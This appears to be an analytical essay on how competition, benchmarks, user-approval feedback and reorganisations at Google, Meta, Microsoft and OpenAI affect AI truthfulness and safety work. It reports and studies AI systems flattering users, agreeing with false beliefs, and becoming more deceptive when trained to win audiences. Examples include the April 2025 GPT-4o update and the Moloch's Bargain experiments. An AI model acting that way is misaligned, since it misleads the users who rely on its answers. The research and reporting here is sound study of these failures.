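If labs focus their research on what headline benchmark scores measure, models should gain knowledge faster than they learn to admit ignorance. OpenAI's results on AA-Omniscience fit this. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 39% to 57%, but the hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions answered wrongly instead of declined, rose from 81% to 86%. Users still benefited, because wrong answers fell from about 49 to 37 per 100 questions, but only because the model knew more. The hallucination rate may have risen partly because the remaining questions were harder, and the test settings may have differed.

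OpenAI says that scoreboards counting only accuracy dominate model cards, the documents companies use to describe a new model. Specialised hallucination tests have to compete with these scoreboards for attention. According to the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey that Kalai and colleagues quote, such tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

Labs have released models that lose points by abstaining, which is the main evidence against a simple link. OpenAI replaced o4-mini with a model that scored lower on SimpleQA accuracy, and published the abstention and error rates with GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus declined 30% of the memory questions in FACTS, compared with 1.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and ranked eleventh of 15 models overall. A lab that cared only about accuracy scores would have trained the model to answer more often. Anthropic's heavy sales to businesses may explain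 why it didn't, but these results don't show any company's reasons.

Abstention rates have also risen and fallen across OpenAI's models. In 2024 OpenAI found that its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, declined SimpleQA questions more often than its ordinary models did. The later o4-mini, also a reasoning model, declined 1% of them. A drop like that would be hard to explain if abstention had been a firm priority at OpenAI throughout. It seems more likely that the rate changed as researchers pursued other goals.

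Benchmarks probably influence factuality research most where customers can't see the errors. Google acted on the AI Overviews answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks without needing a benchmark, because millions of people could recognise the mistakes. Few people can recognise a wrong drug-approval date or a misquoted statute, so buyers comparing models on such questions depend on published scores.

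Large customers can also write their own tests. CJR's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* (2025) argues that the benchmarks AI companies use don't measure what matters in a newsroom. A newspaper could put 200 questions from its archive to each chatbot, subtract nine points for every error, and subscribe to the one with the highest score. If enough customers bought models this way, a research manager could ask for compute to work on abstention and cite the contracts that work would win.

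## When user approval conflicts with truthful answers

A lab can judge its models by whether users press a thumbs-up button, which of two answers they pick, and whether they come back the next day. Few users mark answers down for each error, but approval and truth usually go together because people dislike answers they know are wrong. The two conflict when a user is mistaken and would rather not hear it. Someone who shows a chatbot a bad business plan may give a thumbs-up to praise and a thumbs-down to an accurate list of the plan's faults. Telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

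### How a small bias grows

In human-feedback training, a reward model learns which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before this training, the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Raters who compare the two kinds of answer choose agreement 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. By the paper's formulas, light training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5, which raises agreement from 30% to 39%. If the lab trains three times as hard, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 three times and agreement reaches 59%, even though the raters are no more biased than before. With the same harder training, a model that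 started at 1% would reach only 3%, so a model that strongly favors the correct answer before training has some protection.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the researchers generated more answers to these questions and kept only the top-scoring one, agreement with the user's mistake increased. On the other questions, the same procedure made the model more truthful. Human feedback therefore pushed towards the truth more often than not in these public reward models, but labs' private ones may be better or worse.

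Earlier work had already suggested that raters contribute to sycophancy. A 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the assistants it tested, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. In another 2024 study, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting points from the reward when an answer agreed with the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind, applied only where the user is wrong, can stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. But the lab needs a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong, and Shapira and colleagues have not tried their penalty on a real model.

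### How much raters favour agreement

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three public collections of human ratings. They did the work at Meta, which has an interest in the results. An AI grader judged how strongly each response validated the user, and it matched human judgements about 92% of the time in two checks.

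The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Collection of ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters acting as users) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

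Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that people simply like flattery. A weak preference could still matter, because Shapira and colleagues show that training can amplify a small bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test whether this happens with these ratings by training a model on them.

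The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the exception, and it is large. Shapira and colleagues suspect that feedback is most biased when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake. Real chatbot users rate answers this way. The figure fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, because the three collections differ in too many other ways.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. They then trained a small Llama model under 20 such sets of instructions, and under 20 that favoured the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%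 with the first group and 36.9% with the second. They had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, however, and when they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

Personalisation, a feature that labs sell, had a larger effect. Across 14 models from five companies, putting a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile being the user's own. The study was a stress test with artificial profiles and questions, so it does not estimate how often this happens in daily use.

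### Training models to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience and then measured how much the models deceived it. The models had three tasks: selling a product based on its real Amazon description, campaigning for a candidate based on the candidate's biography, and posting about a news story based on an article.

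El and Zou had a model write two versions of each message. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the finished messages with the source material and flagged problems. The table gives the results of the second method.

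| Share of messages flagged | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

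Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. But the paper's most striking number, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, reflects a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

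The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two Llama results come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by about 6%. Under both methods, Qwen misrepresented products more often, but its sales barely improved.

Real people also favored the trained model's version when they compared pairs of Llama's sales pitches, choosing it in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

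The simulated readers saw only the messages, so they couldn't catch a lie. A real customer who receives a case that isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review. The experiment is most relevant where people can't check what they read, as with many of the factual questions they ask chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally trained a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and released it to the public. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. It finished rolling out the latest on 25 April.

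The new version of ChatGPT flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), a newsletter article, cites a Bloomberg report in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from OpenAI itself, chiefly from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

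OpenAI put the update through four kinds of checks before release:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.
- In a live trial, a small group of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it.
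- Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem.

No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the company had not yet made their work part of the process. Managers went ahead with the release because the numbers were favourable, despite the experts' unease. The company later called this the wrong decision.

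The live trial was a poor safeguard in this case because it measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both the training and the trial. The experts' conversations were the only check that did not depend on a score, and they came closest to finding the fault.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when live trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known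 limitations.

If OpenAI has kept that promise, staff who work on factuality now have grounds to stop a launch, which they lacked before. The company's other remedy is weaker. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when flattery eventually annoys users or leads them into trouble they recognise, but not when they stay happy with a false answer.

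### Rankings by user vote

Labs also compete for the approval of people who aren't their customers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings, where a win over a strong opponent counts for more. Labs announce first-place rankings, which bring them publicity.

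Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that a version of Llama 4, Meta's new model, came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when Meta entered it on a leaderboard in April 2025. The version that the public could download lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled answers. The leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of its comparisons between models' answers. According to The Decoder (2025), Llama 4's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

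Meta had called its entry "experimental", and according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, no rule specifically forbade customised models. But Meta did not point out that the model with that score was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". A Meta executive denied manipulating the results. When the unmodified model entered the ranking, it placed below rivals that were months old, Neowin reported.

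*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Companies could see each version's score and publish only the best one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained that its own models appeared too rarely.

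They argue that a lab can gain from this by luck alone. To show this, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. In a simulation, picking the best of many versions raised the score by much more, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase: about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

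The operator, now called Arena, replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, and that the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It calculated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. Arena also denied favouring large companies or keeping its policy secret, noting that in March 2024 it had published rules on testing unreleased models. But it agreed that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the new score as provisional until users had cast 2,000 fresh votes.

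Arena is probably right that the effect of luck fades. But a lab that tests 27 versions learns which style voters prefer, and that advantage lasts. Arena regards this as a benefit because private tests help companies find their best models. If "best" means most popular, the lab may be selecting for long, cheerful answers, or for siding with users on mistaken moral claims, a tendency Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in votes from the same site.

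Labs can also train on the requests and votes they collect on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. In the researchers' experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

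### OpenAI's code red

In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red to improve ChatGPT, which had about 800 million users. Anthropic was also a threat because its Claude models were quickly getting better at writing code.

The Financial Times report syndicated in The Irish Times describes a reorganisation around the chatbot, and one person said OpenAI had closed projects unrelated to language models. But those closures took place throughout the previous year, so the code red can't have caused all of them. The report doesn't name any project that Altman postponed under the code red.

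The effect on truthfulness was uncertain, because a better chatbot might be more accurate or only more pleasant to use. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that the company's advantage now lies more in users' habits than in having the best model. If its leaders agree with her, they will have a strong reason to give compute to research on what keeps people coming back.

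### Would a monopolist do the same?

A company with no rivals could easily train a sycophantic model. Shapira and colleagues' mathematics doesn't assume a competitor. The model learns to agree because raters reward agreement, and a monopolist would also want raters, since human feedback makes models more useful. It might also want people to use its chatbot more often so it could sell subscriptions or advertising. OpenAI attributed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy to its reward signals and tests, and didn't mention a rival or a deadline. A company has reasons to leave such things out, but the faults OpenAI described are enough to explain the sycophancy.

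*Moloch's Bargain* studies competition but doesn't establish whether deception rises because the model has a rival or because it seeks approval. El and Zou had the model's messages compete against each other, and they never varied the number of competitors. They could separate the two causes by showing readers a single sales pitch and asking whether they would buy. If deception rose just as much, the cause would be the pursuit of approval rather than the presence of a rival.

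Competition can change how much a lab loses by being honest. Suppose a chatbot corrects a million users and annoys 100,000 of them. If an equally good chatbot is one click away, perhaps 30,000 leave, while a monopolist might lose 2,000. A lab with rivals also loses more if it is caught flattering people, which may be one reason OpenAI acted within days. But users notice a correction at once, and may not discover for months, if ever, that they should have been corrected. Competition therefore probably favours subtle sycophancy but discourages sycophancy as obvious as it was in April 2025. Public rankings, which would hardly matter to a company without rivals, add to the competitive pressure.

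Competing labs have produced models that differ widely in how often they wrongly agree with users. When given no user profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested inappropriately agreed with users at rates ranging from 0.2% to 48%. Differences in the models' age and size explain some of this gap. But several of the companies sell to the same customers, so a lab under competitive pressure still has considerable room to decide how often its model tells people they are wrong.

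## What happens to safety and factuality work when research groups merge

How often a chatbot corrects its users depends partly on who at the company can insist on it, and a reorganisation can change who has that power. Google merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023, and Meta has rearranged its own several times since then. Microsoft closed a team that raised ethical questions with its product designers. Merging research groups can affect the priority of safety and factuality work in four ways.

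Managers usually look for duplicate programmes to cut. Suppose two labs each have a team trying to detect false statements, using different methods, and each team has an independent 40% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If the merged lab keeps a single, larger team with a 50% chance, it saves money but is less likely to build a working detector.

Merged groups can also pool their compute for one flagship model. Suppose each lab has 100 units of compute and spends 60 on its main model, 5 on safety research and 35 on everything else. After merging, they spend 150 of their 200 units on one much larger model. If safety research keeps the same share of the compute left over, it gets about 6 units, down from a combined 10, even though nobody decided to cut it.

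A research leader who used to be responsible only for discoveries may become responsible for launch dates as well. When the safety team asks for another month of tests, that leader has to weigh the request against a launch date they have promised.

A merger can strengthen safety work if it gives safety staff access to the company's strongest models. Researchers in a separate group may have to test an older model or wait until the new one is finished. If they work alongside the developers, they can find a fault during post-training and get it corrected before release.

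The public evidence on these effects consists of before-and-after accounts, with no comparison to similar labs that faced the same rivals in the same years but didn't reorganise. ChatGPT came out less than five months before Google's merger, so either could explain a change at Google later in 2023. Dates help a little, because a merger can't have caused what happened before it.

### Google's ethics team before ChatGPT

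Google's best-known conflict over AI ethics began two years before ChatGPT's release. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team until the company forced out Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021. Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, but she says it fired her. The company said Mitchell had broken its conduct and security rules.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, reports that more than a dozen current and former employees called the removals a turning point. Google put its responsible-AI work under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, who promised to double the size of the ethics team. But one former employee who asked to work on fairness said managers kept discouraging it because it got in the way of "real work", and that this affected a performance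 review.

Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google's cloud business. Reviews were required for research papers and for AI research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Google's ethics staff therefore had little power over most products even before ChatGPT or the merger.

After ChatGPT's release, Google lowered the standards in its product reviews. It scored each product's readiness in several categories. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group that upheld Google's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Employees said Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

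### The Bard launch

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A promotional video included Bard's incorrect answer that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken them, as The Conversation explained. Reuters (2023), which first pointed out the error, reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February, with its shares down nearly 9% at one point.

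Reuters attributed the $100 billion loss not only to the one false sentence that often gets all the blame, but also to a disappointing company event that day and investors' fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, whose shares rose about 3%. Investors worried about a hallucination would have wanted Google to check its chatbot more carefully, while those worried about Microsoft would have wanted it to move faster.

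Google employees tested Bard before it opened to the public. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said some of its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

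In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. She said the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

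Whichever account is right, the reviewers could advise against the launch but couldn't stop it. They may also have been too cautious, since other employees thought Google had checked Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. Google opened Bard to the public in March and merged its research groups in April. The pressure to catch up with OpenAI had weakened safety review before the merger.

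### Brain and DeepMind become one lab

On 20 April 2023 Pichai combined the Brain team from Google Research with DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Pichai wanted one focused team backed by Google's computing resources. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the changes would help them develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly".

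A year later, Hassabis gave Kantrowitz (2024) a more practical explanation for the merger, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis's Q&A With Big Technology on AI*. He said that projects such as Gemini, Google's new family of models, needed so many people and so much compute that it made sense to combine the groups. He added that AI was now ready for products, which required a different arrangement from the one used for exploratory research five or ten years earlier.

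The merger also ended duplicate work on language models. Google's researchers had built LaMDA and PaLM, while DeepMind had built Gopher and Chinchilla. Gemini replaced both lines. Over the next three years, Google moved several more teams into or out of the merged lab.

| Date | Move | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind | To work closer to the people building the models |
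| October 2024 | Gemini app team to DeepMind | To get better feedback and release new models in the app faster |
| September 2026 | AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs | To bring Google's responsibility teams closer together |

Pichai announced the April 2024 moves in Google's *Building for our AI future*. According to PYMNTS's *Google Consolidates AI-Building Teams Across Research and DeepMind*, he moved other responsibility teams to the company's central Trust and Safety group and promised to invest more in testing AI features for vulnerabilities. He also credited an earlier merger of infrastructure teams with "smarter compute allocation". Without a compute breakdown like the one Anthropic published in 2026, outsiders can't tell whether safety research got more or less.

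There is better evidence that DeepMind's safety staff grew. In February 2024 it announced an AI Safety and Alignment organisation, built partly from existing teams (Mutisi, 2024, *Google DeepMind establishes new organization concentrating on AI safety*). Its leader, Anca Dragan, split her time between DeepMind and a professorship at the University of California, Berkeley. She told TechCrunch that she wanted models to understand human preferences better, resist attacks and "know what they don't know". The last of these is also a goal of factuality research, so the new organisation's work overlapped with that of the factuality teams.

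Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in August 2024 that their artificial general intelligence safety group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together, these increases would nearly double its size. The figures are self-reported and don't show how large the group was, but they are evidence that safety work can grow after research groups merge. Another part of Dragan's organisation worked on safety training for the current Gemini models, which would have been harder to do from outside the lab that built them.

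The lab's leaders also became more directly responsible for products. When the Gemini app team joined DeepMind in October 2024, its head, Sissie Hsiao, began reporting to Hassabis, according to Mobile World Live. Hassabis then ran the research, the safety organisation and the chatbot. Five months later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The timing fits the concern that responsibility for release dates weakens safety work, but Google had already overridden its reviewers on Bard before the merger. The merger also can't fully explain DeepMind's later limits on publishing, because Dean had restricted papers at Google two months before it.

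### Factuality research before and after the merger

Research papers list their authors' employers, so they help show what happened to factuality work. Before the merger, Google Research and DeepMind were both trying to make models generate only claims that reliable sources support.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google Research proposed a test of whether a source supports a model's statement. Human raters read both and judged whether a writer could fairly add "according to" that source in front of the statement. Other researchers could use the test to measure how often sources supported a model's answers. Google's researchers used a related measure, groundedness, for the LaMDA chatbot, which they also trained to look up information before answering.

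In March 2022, Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind presented GopherCite, which supported its answers with quotations from web pages. Raters found the answer and evidence satisfactory for 80% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The figure rose to 90% when GopherCite skipped the third of the questions where its confidence was lowest. Menick and colleagues warned that a claim with a supporting quotation can still be false. Google's AI Overviews had this problem two years later, when one repeated a satirical article's advice to eat rocks.

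DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow followed in September 2022. It could search Google for evidence, and raters judged its answers to factual questions plausible and supported 78% of the time. Hassabis told Time magazine that DeepMind was considering a private trial of Sparrow in 2023.

Some of the same people continued the attribution research after the merger. Dipanjan Das and Gaurav Singh Tomar worked on the 2021 attribution paper and later on Google's FACTS Grounding test, whose creators came from both Google DeepMind and Google Research. Das also helped build SimpleQA Verified in 2025.

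DeepMind's separate work on chatbots that cite sources seems to have ended. Google put its effort into Bard and Gemini, and Sparrow never became a public product. Several of GopherCite's creators also left. By mid-2024, Nat McAleese and Maja Trębacz were publishing research at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving had joined the British government's AI Safety Institute. The merged lab may have dropped a duplicate programme, but OpenAI was hiring from many labs at the time, and author lists don't show why anyone left.

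Similar methods appeared in Google's products. In September 2023 Bard gained a button that compared its statements with search results and highlighted those the results seemed to support or contradict. In its annual report on responsible AI, Google (2026) says it uses Search to ground answers that need recent or authoritative information. Factuality research therefore survived the merger, though more of it now focused on improving and testing one family of models. Its commercial value probably helped, since Google's main business depends on people trusting its answers.

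### DeepMind in 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis write in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Neither executive's message to staff mentions the safety or responsibility teams. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that Dean and several colleagues left to start a company in which Google will invest.

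Three DeepMind engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. They said that DeepMind would also lose some of its independence without its own chief executive. A Google spokesperson disputed that power had shifted and said that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

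The reshuffle followed three missed release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. The engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritise coding. One said the company had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals improved their coding agents. If this is right, a merged lab can neglect even commercially valuable capability research when it falls outside the current priority. Safety research is more vulnerable to this neglect because fewer customers complain when it falls behind.

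A lab can also lose safety staff when it works more closely with its parent company. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the American military use Gemini on classified networks. He said he had spent months arguing inside the company without result.

In September Google moved about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying chatbots' psychological effects on users. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that team members feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work, without which they might not know which questions to ask. Some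 asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

The staff also worried about their independence and their ability to find cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Google denied that the move would harm its safety programmes, saying it would better equip the responsibility teams to inform the safety of its models. The team that moved would reportedly keep its access to DeepMind's compute, and other safety teams, including those working on model behaviour, privacy and security, stayed in the lab.

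In 2024 Google moved responsibility staff into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models, but in 2026 it moved staff out to bring them closer to other responsibility teams. Some of the people affected asked to stay, evidently because they thought being close to the models mattered more. Their requests are the best public evidence that working inside the lab has practical value for safety staff, though these people may also have wanted to remain at a prestigious research lab.

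Leaving DeepMind could make the team more independent, because its managers are no longer responsible for the next Gemini's release date. But an executive who lobbies governments for Google has other reasons to dislike a bad test result. Much depends on whether the team still has a say in releases. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the lab's research and projects, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists the vice-president for responsibility as one of the council's two chairs. Keeping that arrangement could help preserve the team's influence.

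By November Google had released several new Gemini models that rivalled the best from other labs. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero", according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He also said Google would keep human oversight as models increasingly helped build their successors.

Investors were adding to the pressure. In October Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day after investors reacted coolly to its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year, according to Morris's account of the interview in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Google's recovery may not have resulted from the August reshuffle. Kavukcuoglu said the lab had decided on the necessary investments six or seven months before the interview, well before he took charge.

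### Meta's repeated reorganisations

Meta was also under pressure to move faster after ChatGPT. In January 2023, The Washington Post cited an employee who said that staff had recently shared memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. That November, the news site The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team, created in 2019. Most members joined the group building generative-AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure.

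Meta said it wanted these staff closer to the development of its core products and technologies, and that they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. OpenAI made a similar argument six months later, when it spread the work of its superintelligence alignment team across its research groups. Moving safety staff into a product group can give them earlier access to models, but it also makes them answerable to managers with launch dates. Meta gave no figures on how much time the staff it moved still spent on safety, so it's hard to know which effect mattered more.

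Meta did most of its long-term research at FAIR, a lab that Yann LeCun founded in 2013. FAIR's work on retrieval-augmented generation shows why exploratory research can matter for factuality. Its researchers introduced this early form of the retrieval method that AI Overviews use in 2020, with University College London and New York University. They published it more than two years before ChatGPT made factual chatbots a large business.

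In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put FAIR in the same part of the company as the generative-AI product group so that its discoveries would reach users more directly. In May 2025, a few weeks after the trouble over Llama 4's leaderboard entry, Meta split the product group into one team for the Meta AI assistant and AI features in apps such as Instagram, and another for the underlying models. FAIR stayed separate but lost a multimedia team to the models group. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, told staff that the reorganization was meant to give each group more ownership and make it less dependent on others.

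That structure lasted about five weeks. At the end of June, Zuckerberg put FAIR, the product teams and a new group for frontier models into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Wang's data company, Scale AI. By August, Wang was describing FAIR as a source of ideas for the new group's large training runs.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and its AI product and infrastructure teams. It spared the frontier-model group, which was still hiring. Wang told employees that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision and would give each person more responsibility. LeCun announced the next month that he was leaving to start a company.

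Of these cases, Meta's October cuts are the clearest sign of a company protecting its flagship model at the expense of other research. They don't show how much safety or factuality work Meta lost, because FAIR studied many subjects and Meta didn't break down the cuts by topic. Frequent reorganisation may also do harm. A safety researcher who needs a year for a study could have had three sets of managers in that time, each with different priorities.

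By August 2026 Meta had partly caught up with its competitors on capability. The head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that a Meta model ranked above the strongest one Google had released. The ranking measures overall performance, so Meta's supporters could cite it as a sign that the reorganisation worked, but it provides little evidence about whether the company's models had become safer.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

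Microsoft reduced its ethics staff without merging any research groups. Its ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft transferred most of them to other teams in October 2022, leaving about seven, and closed the team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts.

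Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported the closure that March, drawing on interviews with former employees and a recording of an internal meeting. In the recording, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, told staff that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He said the team was evolving instead of disappearing, and that more of the work would happen inside product groups.

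Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. The company said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in that office and across its product teams over the previous six years. Former members of the ethics team told Platformer that the office wrote principles and their team had turned them into product changes. If they were right, Microsoft could have more people working on responsible AI overall but fewer whose main job was to challenge a design before launch.

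For example, members of the team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's technology to make pictures, could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. They suggested blocking requests that used an artist's name. They told Platformer that Microsoft did not adopt their suggestions before testing the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the concerns.

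Microsoft had cut the team to about seven people in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By then the company had privileged access to OpenAI's models and saw a chance to get them into products before its rivals, so it already had a commercial reason to shorten reviews.

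## Separate safety teams compared with safety inside research and product teams

Microsoft and Meta each broke up an ethics team and defended the decision by saying that the team's work would continue closer to their products. A company in a hurry may like this arrangement even if it doesn't make the products safer.

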